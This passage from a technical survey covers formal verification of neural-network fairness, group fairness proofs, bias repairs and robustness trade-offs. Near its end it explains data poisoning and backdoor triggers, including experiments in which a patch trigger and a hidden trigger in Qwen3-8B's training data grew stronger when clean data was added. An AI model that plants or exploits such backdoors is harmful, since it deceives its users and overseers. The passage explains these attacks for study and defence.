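and approves anyone who scores at least 0. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, make x₁ the protected attribute, with values from 0 to 8, and let x₂ vary from −1 to 1. The applicant (4, 0) scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 and gets the loan. The applicant (8, 1) scores 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 and doesn't, so the network is unfair at (4, 0).

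The point (8, 0) also scores −0.6, so the change in x₂ isn't the cause. When x₂ is 0, the decision flips once x₁ exceeds 5. The earlier proof covered only values of x₁ up to 3, where the network approves everyone.

It's worth checking which attribute changed the decision, because a small difference in an unprotected attribute can make an unbiased model fail the fairness check. Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves anyone who earns at least £30,000. If the check treats incomes within £1,000 as similar, a man on £30,200 and a woman on £29,800 count as similar but get different decisions. As with global robustness, any model with a cut-off fails this way for people close to it.

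Tumlin and colleagues measured the effect on two small networks that predict income from US census data. When only the sensitive attribute could change, their tool certified one network as fair for 89% of the people tested and the other for 87%. When the remaining inputs could also change by up to 0.10, the shares fell to 22% and 27%. Some of that fall is unavoidable for any useful model.

### Checking every possible person

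For one person, the original decision is already known, so the verifier has to examine only the alternatives. In the global version both people can vary, so the verifier runs x through one copy of the network and x′ through another, and searches for scores on opposite sides of the cut-off. A network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of active and inactive units, and two copies have up to about 10^60.

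*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) joins the two copies into one larger network that outputs whether their decisions differ. This turns the search for a pair into a search for a single input. An ordinary robustness verifier given the full range of applicants would try to prove that they all get the same decision. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, gave the verifier α,β-CROWN a merged network instead, and it found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

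Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks trained on bank marketing, credit and census data, 16 of them from the data science site Kaggle. A general-purpose solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, divides the possible inputs into hundreds or thousands of pieces and removes the neurons that stay inactive throughout each piece, to give the solver a smaller network. If that isn't enough, it also removes neurons that only appear inactive in simulations. In that case the proof applies to the trimmed network, so the developer would have to use that one.

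Biswas and Rajan report that they verified 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, but "verified" here means that the tool reached an answer, and all 19 answers were counterexamples. In longer runs with smaller pieces, the tool found counterexamples for three more networks. It proved none of the 25 fair, though some came close. For one credit network, it proved 199 of 201 pieces fair and found a counterexample in each of the other two.

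### How much of the input space is fair?

A single counterexample doesn't show how common unfairness is. In the small network, suppose the protected attribute x₁ can only be 0 or 8. When x₁ = 0, the score is 1 − 0.6|x₂|, which is at least 0.4. When x₁ = 8, the score is −0.6 for every x₂. Every applicant's decision therefore depends on x₁, so the network is unfair for 100% of inputs.

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, makes this kind of calculation piece by piece. It bounds the scores for both values of the protected attribute. If both sets of scores lie on the same side of the cut-off, the piece is fair, and if they lie on opposite sides, it is unfair. Otherwise the tool splits the piece and tries again. In an invented hiring example with 30 pairs of applicants, the first split proves 12 pairs fair, or 40%, and the next proves another six.

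Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the same 25 networks and seven new ones trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending. The table gives the range of results across the networks for each dataset:

| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18 to 300 | 84% to 96% | 0% | 4% to 16% |
| German credit, age | 5 | 9 to 124 | 33% to 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% to 67% |
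| US census, sex | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19% to 91% | 0% | 9% to 81% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97% to 98% | 2% to 3% | 0% |

The tool found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none is fair for every possible input. Most of the counterexamples lay in pieces that also contained fair pairs, and the tool counts such a piece as undecided once it stops splitting it. No run took more than about eight minutes.

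The network with 10,000 neurons was fully settled in under two minutes, while a census network with 128 neurons remained 81% undecided. Much of the difference probably comes from how many different people the inputs can describe. In the COMPAS results, each counterexample accounts for 0.16% of the space, which implies only about 625 pieces, few enough that a computer could probably have checked them one by one. One of the German credit networks has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, although the dataset describes only 1,000 people.

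These percentages give every possible input the same weight, so "91% fair" doesn't mean the network treats 91% of real applicants fairly. One pair Fairify found is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Kim and colleagues say their method could weight inputs by how common they are. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) makes the related criticism that verifiers such as Fairify don't distinguish between counterexamples, so they give a developer no way to decide which to deal with first.

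### Group fairness proofs need a population

A group's approval rate depends on who applies, so a proof about it needs a probability distribution over applicants. In *Quantifying Program Bias*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) call this distribution a population model and write it as a short program that generates random people. Their example is the invented hiring program that Akash and colleagues later tested, in which minority applicants attend colleges that rank five places lower on average.

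If college ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, and years of experience average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the program hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority. The ratio of the minority rate to the majority rate is 0.48, below the 0.9 that the example requires. Albarghouthi and colleagues changed the rule to give experience five times as much weight. The rates become about 87% and 82%, and the ratio rises to 0.95, which meets the requirement.

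Their tool, FairSquare, reaches such results without sampling. The applicants the program hires form a region in a space with one axis per attribute. FairSquare fills this region with boxes whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The sum of those probabilities is a lower bound on the hiring rate. Boxes in the region of rejected applicants give an upper bound. The tool adds boxes until both bounds on the ratio lie on the same side of the limit.

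Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 small programs that predict income, each with three population models. Of these 39 problems, FairSquare proved 21 fair and 11 unfair, and could not settle the other seven within its time limits. The largest neural network among the programs had 37 parameters.

VeriFair, the tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, settled all 39. It draws random people from the population model and runs the classifier on them until the chance of a wrong verdict is below a chosen limit, such as one in 10 billion. Because it only has to run the classifier, it also works on large networks. In about ten minutes it checked a network with 16 million parameters that recognises sketches of dogs. The requirement was a recognition rate for sketches from outside the United States of at least 85% of the rate for American ones. The network failed,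 with a ratio of about 59%.

VeriFair takes much longer when the ratio is close to the limit, because it needs more samples. With the limit lowered to 0.60, it took 84 hours to reach an answer. At 0.59, it still had no answer after 96 hours.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes newer work by Boetius and colleagues that applies branch and bound to group fairness. The method still needs a distribution over the inputs.

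### When the population model is wrong

If minority applicants' colleges actually rank 15 places lower instead of five, the revised hiring program accepts about 71% of minority applicants. The ratio falls to 0.82, below the required 0.9, even though the proof contains no mistake. VeriFair's one-in-10-billion limit doesn't protect against this because it covers only unlucky samples.

In the FairSquare experiments, the choice of population model often decided the result. A decision tree with four conditions was fair when the population model treated all attributes as independent, but unfair under both models that included correlations between them. None of the decision trees used sex as an input.

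*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a population model based on census data, and that organisations would have to prove their programs fair under that model. This would stop a company from choosing a model because its program passes under it. But the people who apply to a particular company may differ greatly from the census population.

A proof could instead cover a range of populations. The revised hiring program passes for any gap up to about nine places, and an employer could compare that limit with its own applicants. VeriFair can also run on real applicants as they arrive, which removes the need for a population model. However, an unfair program would then make decisions about people until the tool had enough data to detect the unfairness.

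An individual fairness proof doesn't have this weakness, because it holds for every input in its range, however rare. But Biswas and Rajan take that range from the training data, so their proofs don't cover an applicant with a value outside it.

### Training a network to be fair from the start

Verifiers refute the fairness of most trained networks, so Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a fair network and try to keep it fair during training. An untrained network with tiny random parameters is usually easy to verify and may well give everyone the same answer. Fairify proved such starting networks fair for six datasets, in 2 to 38 minutes each.

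During training, the algorithm sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a random different value. For an attribute with k values, it keeps the true value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

If k is 2 and γ is 0, p is one half, so the attribute is pure noise. The aim is to choose γ so that updates favouring one group cancel out on average.

Zhang and Sun then changed the protected attribute of every person in the test data. No decision changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute, while networks trained the ordinary way changed their decisions for 3% to 74% of people. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, with the largest drop on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%.

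Zhang and Sun describe the trained networks as formally proved fair, but their argument supports a weaker claim. The central theorem states that an update is "expected" to preserve fairness. Its proof relies on small steps and on averages over random draws, but a training run uses only one set of draws. Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the starting networks and tested the trained ones on sample data. A verifier, if it finished in time, might settle whether a particular trained network is fair.

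### What a proof leaves out

An engineer can satisfy the strict definition of individual fairness without a verifier by never giving the model the protected attribute. A proof is still useful for a model that does take the attribute, such as one bought from a supplier, but for the strict definition it guarantees no more than deleting the attribute would. In the earlier loan example, deleting race left 12.8 points of a 20-point racial gap because neighbourhood acted as a proxy for race.

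*CAFP* (2026) averages a model's outputs over both values of the protected attribute, so the result does not depend on that attribute. The paper proves that the groups then get equal rates if they are the same size and all other features are independent of group membership. In real data, income, education and address are rarely independent of group membership.

Sometimes the fairness property being verified is wrong. In the earlier blood marker example, one small group of patients needs a cut-off of 40 instead of 50. A model proved to ignore group membership has to use the same cut-off for everyone with the same readings, so the fairness requirement rules out the lower cut-off that this group needs.

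A proof of equal opportunity inherits any faults in the labels. If the labels record past selectors' choices, the proof shows only that the model selects the people those selectors chose at the same rate in each group. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) notes that few verification frameworks can prove anything useful about the data, partly because the desired properties are hard to express formally.

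They also object that most work verifies models in isolation. A network might be fair on every input, while the software that prepares those inputs records every career break as zero experience. The software that uses the output can also introduce unfairness. The man and his female twin in the gradient search example started with scores of 0.70 and 0.62, both above the cut-off, so a proof about the yes-or-no decision would hold for them. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, the man may get an interview and the woman may not. A proof for that use would have to establish a limit on the difference between the scores.

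### Would a proof have caught the health-cost program?

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that used cost as a proxy for health need and did not use race. It would therefore have passed an individual fairness check on race, even though it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

The program would probably have passed the usual group check too. Black patients made up about 12% of patients in the study but 17.7% of those above the enrolment score, so the program selected them about one and a half times as often as White patients. FairSquare's test requires only that the minority's selection rate be at least 85% of the majority's. A proof of predictive parity with cost as the outcome might also have succeeded, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

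The system would have failed a requirement that equally sick patients have equal chances of enrolment. Checking that requirement would have taken a population model with a measure of sickness separate from cost. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained such a measure from medical records, and then only had to compare averages to reveal the bias.

Defenders of formal verification can reply that even a narrow proof rules out one failure entirely, which testing cannot do when there are trillions of possible inputs. St George's medical school used a program that marked down women. A verifier that varied the applicant's sex could have shown that the program was unfair before it screened anyone.

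The reply is weaker for the health program. A proof that recorded race had no effect would have been correct, and would have given investigators reason to examine the other inputs and the label, but they could have learned the same from the list of inputs. A hospital that read "formally proved fair" might also have stopped looking for bias, so a certificate should state the exact property, such as "changing only a patient's recorded race never changes enrolment".

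## Does repairing one fault worsen the other, or cost accuracy?

Repairing one fault can worsen the other, although recent results show that it doesn't always. Both kinds of repair usually lower accuracy, at least as engineers normally measure it.

### The main repairs

Li and colleagues sort repairs for bias by whether they change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs.

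The simplest change to the data is to collect more examples of a neglected group. If that is impossible, a team can reweight the examples it has. Suppose a training set has 980 patients from a large group and 20 from a small one. Counting each of the 20 as 49 patients gives both groups equal influence, but a wrong label among the 20 then counts 49 times. Neither remedy helps if the label measures the wrong thing, as cost did in the health program.

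A fairness constraint changes what the training minimises. A common version adds a penalty for differences between groups:

average loss + λ × Σₐ |loss for group a − average loss|

When λ is 0, this is ordinary training. Increasing λ brings the groups closer together but lowers average performance.

Separate decision thresholds keep the model unchanged but adjust the cut-off for each group, such as 40 instead of 50 in the blood marker example. The system then has to know each person's group to make a decision, and US law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests.

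For adversarial sensitivity, the main repair is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches, usually by projected gradient descent, for the change δ to each training example that most increases the loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

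### ProF: a repair with a proof

Retraining may be impossible if a company bought the model and doesn't have the original data. ProF, a tool by Ma and colleagues, repairs an existing network using data on 100 people whom the repaired network must treat fairly, plus a few hundred training examples that help preserve accuracy.

For each of the 100, ProF takes the set of everyone who counts as similar and calculates bounds on the network's internal signals across that set. It adjusts the earlier layers to bring these bounds closer together. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in each set the same decision.

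In the small lending network, which subtracts 0.1 times each of its two ReLUs from 1, tighter bounds allow a smaller change to the weights. Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to reach 14 at once, so a repair based on them has to shrink both weights to 1/28, or 0.036. Linear bounds limit the sum of the ReLUs to 19.6, so the weights need to shrink only to 0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, so shrinking them to 0.0625 would be enough. All three repairs meet this definition of fairness by approving everyone in the set, which may be a poor way to lend.

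Ma and colleagues tested their repair method, ProF, on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They proved that each repaired network treats all 100 chosen people the same as everyone similar to them. For everyone else, they measured fairness without proving it. The share of discriminatory instances in the full datasets fell from an average of 10.56% to 0.43%, a reduction of 95.93%. The best earlier method, GRFT, reduced it by 71.44%, although it did better than ProF on race in the census data. Average accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points with ProF and 3.32 with GRFT.

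Entering the same value of the protected attribute for every applicant would guarantee that two applicants who differ only in that attribute get the same decision. This would take less effort than ProF, but Ma and colleagues did not compare the two methods. ProF is more useful when the decision must also stay the same despite small differences in other attributes. In tests that allowed such differences, it reduced the number of discriminatory instances by 92%.

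### Adversarial training and weak classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training can help some classes much more than others. They trained the same type of network twice on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures in each class, and attacked both networks with a budget of 8/255:

| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 11.3% | 1.8% |
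| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cats and cars on unaltered images from 9.5 to 28.7 points. It made the network more robust on both classes, but a gap also appeared under attack. The ordinary network had shown no gap there only because it failed on every attacked image.

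Later methods try to narrow these gaps by giving weak classes more weight or adjusting the attack strength for each class. *FERD* (2025), which proposes one such method, still describes the gaps as an inevitable side effect of improving overall robustness.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. For each class, they estimated a lower bound on the average change needed to alter a correct answer. This bound was lowest for cats in 13 networks and for dogs in the other four. The networks' developers had used different training methods, so the cause is probably in the pictures, where cats and dogs look alike.

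Shah and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst class tends to be larger in more robust networks, which they see as a tension between robustness and fairness. The tension looks less serious in their own figures. One weak network has class scores from 0.024 to 0.258, a gap of 0.234. One of the strongest has scores from 0.335 to 0.654, a gap of 0.319, but its worst class scores higher than the weak network's best. A requirement that limited only the gap would favour the network that is worse for every class, so engineers should also set a minimum score for each class.

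### Groups that are easier to attack

Cats and cars are not groups of people, but a similar imbalance can affect people. *Fairness Through Robustness* calls it robustness bias and measures it by the distance d(x) from an input to the nearest point where the model's answer changes. For a group P and a distance τ, the bias is

|P(d(x) > τ for people in P) − P(d(x) > τ for everyone else)|

counting only people whom the model classifies correctly. In an invented example, a classifier makes no mistakes on either of two groups, yet an attacker with a budget of τ can change the answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A slightly different boundary also makes no mistakes, but leaves 30% of each group open to attack. Comparing ordinary error rates could not tell these classifiers apart.

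The paper reports that some subgroups were less robust than others in almost all the image datasets and networks it examined, including two face datasets. Some group will always come last in such a comparison, so the size of the difference matters more than its existence.

### Can fairness constraints make a model easier to attack?

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that fairness and robustness can pull a decision boundary in opposite directions. Their theory uses two equally common classes of numbers. Suppose one class averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The model has to choose one cut-off, and an attacker can shift each number by 0.2. Their formulas give these results:

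| Aim | Cut-off | Error, narrow class | Error, wide class | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| Equal errors | −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Lowest error under attack | 0.39 | 8.2% | 38.1% | 26.8% |

Equalising the errors requires moving the model's cut-off into the narrow class, where examples are packed closely together and a small shift changes many answers. The most robust cut-off lies further from those examples and increases the errors on the wide class, as adversarial training did for cats.

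The theory assumes the protected group and the correct answer are the same thing, which isn't true in hiring or lending. Tran and colleagues report the same conflict in experiments on images, including faces. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that giving a small group more influence during training can make that group easier to attack.

A newer experiment on census data found less conflict. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000, and let the attacker change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. For a small neural network, the averages over three runs were:

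| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Selection gap, attacked | Gap among high earners, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | +6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | +9.9 points |
| Adversarial with fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The selection gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the share of women. The last column is the same difference among actual high earners.

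The ordinary network had a selection gap of 18.6 points without an attack, and the attack widened it by 5.6 points. Adversarial training prevented most of that increase but barely changed the original gap, so repairing adversarial sensitivity alone would have left the bias in place.

Adding the fairness limit reduced accuracy by 3.2 points on unaltered data and 3.1 points under attack, so the network was less accurate but no easier to attack. This result narrows Tran and colleagues' conclusion but does not refute it, because Rivas and Frank did not test a fairness limit without adversarial training and used a different measure of fairness.

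With the fairness limit, however, the network recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men, the reverse of what it did without the limit. High earners are more common among the men in this data, so selecting both sexes at similar rates means missing more of the men who qualify. The network also narrowed the gap in selection rates mostly by selecting fewer men. On unaltered data, the men's rate fell by 6.4 percentage points, while the women's rose by 1.8.

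The gaps among high earners varied by about 5 points between runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain. The test attack was also fairly weak, with a single starting point per person, and a stronger one might lower all the accuracy figures in the attacked column.

### How much accuracy does robustness cost?

A robust model can't rely on the faint textures that Ilyas and colleagues showed to be informative, so we should expect it to lose some accuracy. Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 15.5% of unaltered images, about twice as many as their ordinary network.

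Adversarial training now reduces accuracy less than it once did. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies only 6.3% of unaltered images, slightly fewer than Xu and colleagues' ordinary network. But the RobustBench network had far more training images, and ordinary training with the same resources would probably do better still. On the census data, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Rivas and Frank's small network by 0.7 percentage points and that of a simpler linear model by 2.4 points. Certified training reduces accuracy far more, as the 2026 competition's results at 8/255 showed.

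An engineer should compare this cost with the chance of an attack. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and none of the attacked ones, while its robust replacement is right on 90% and 60%. If a share q of inputs are attacks, the replacement makes fewer mistakes when

0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q > 0.95 × (1 − q)

which happens once q exceeds about 7.7%. An insurer might accept the cost at a much lower share, because a successful fraud costs more than an ordinary mistake.

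### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable under demographic parity when base rates differ between groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites a proof of this by Zhao and Gordon. Suppose 50% of group a and 30% of group b are qualified. A perfect model selects exactly those people. A model that selects 40% of each group must wrongly reject at least 10% of group a and wrongly accept at least 10% of group b. If the groups are the same size, its accuracy can't exceed 90%.

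Equal opportunity has no such built-in cost, since a perfect model satisfies it. Real models are imperfect, so enforcing it may still reduce accuracy.

Critics of the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy reply that biased labels make the loss of accuracy look larger than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each is qualified, but past selectors wrongly rejected some people in group b, so the records show only 30% of that group as qualified. A model that classifies everyone correctly will disagree with the records for 20% of group b, so its measured accuracy over both groups will be 90%. A model that copies the selectors' decisions will score 100%. Replacing the second model with the first would look like a loss of 10 points, although real accuracy would rise from 90% to 100%.

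The reply is right about cases such as St George's medical school, where the labels were the selectors' own decisions, but it doesn't apply when the labels are sound. A team can't assume that its labels are biased because a repair has lowered its score. It needs an independent measure, such as the judgments of the two trained reviewers in the call-centre requirement, to know how much accuracy the repair lost, if any.

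### Deliberately corrupted training data

Shafique and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, from attacks that alter only the inputs to a finished model. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark on an image. A backdoor involves both faults, since distorted training data creates it and a small, chosen change to an input triggers it.

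Repairs for bias can make poisoning more effective. Some methods help small groups by giving more weight to examples on which the model performs poorly. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that these methods can't distinguish genuine minority examples from poisoned ones, and so amplify both. Defences that remove suspicious examples also discard genuine minority examples. In the reweighted medical data, a poisoned record in the small group would count 49 times. A filter that removed ten genuine patients would delete half of that group.

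When several organisations train a model together, the rule that combines their contributions can include a fairness adjustment. *Fairis* (2026) points out that a dishonest participant can exploit this adjustment too.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data in small models rather than dilute it. In one experiment, they took a network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images. These showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

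Clarke and colleagues then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, that share rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

They suggest that the clean images resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned images, the digits 0 to 4 and the patch always appear together, so the network can attribute the label 7 to either. Clean images of the same digits show that the digits alone don't mean 7, which leaves the patch as the explanation for the label.

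The same thing happened with language models. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a German-speaking version of the model had written for a user called Michael. The new model never answered Michael's other questions in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered him in German 72% of the time.

These experiments used two small language models and a tiny image classifier, with poison the researchers designed. Earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues cite found that clean data weakened the poison or made no difference. The kind of clean data also matters. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), clean answers to prompts that contained the trigger reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setup. A team that suspects a particular trigger could therefore add correct examples that include it, but often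 nobody knows what the trigger is.

If a team checks a new batch of data by training a model on that batch alone, it may miss a backdoor that appears only when a model is trained on the full mixture. The team has to test the model trained on all the data, including any clean examples added to repair bias.

### Setting both requirements together

A team that writes separate requirements for fairness and robustness can meet both and still leave one group exposed to attack. For a cancer classifier, a combined requirement might be:

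> In every listed patient group, the classifier shall miss no more than 10% of cancers on unaltered scans, and no more than 15% when an attacker may change each brightness value by up to 2/255. It shall raise a false alarm for no more than 8% of healthy patients in any group.

The limit on false alarms matters because a classifier that always reports cancer would meet the other two limits. Each limit applies to the group's own rate, so the team can't pass by making the classifier worse for everyone else. With 400 cancers per group, the measured miss rate would have to be about 7% or lower to show that the 10% limit holds.

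After every repair, including a change of threshold, the team should rerun both the bias tests and the adversarial tests. The bias tests should measure error rates for each group and, where it makes sense, search for discriminatory instances. The adversarial tests should use newly generated attacks and report the results by group. Any proof about the old parameters does not cover the repaired model. If the team makes one repair at a time, it can tell which one caused a new failure.

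If a team tests 20 repairs and keeps the one with the best results, those results will be partly due to luck. The team should hold back some examples from every group and use them only once, to test the version it intends to release.
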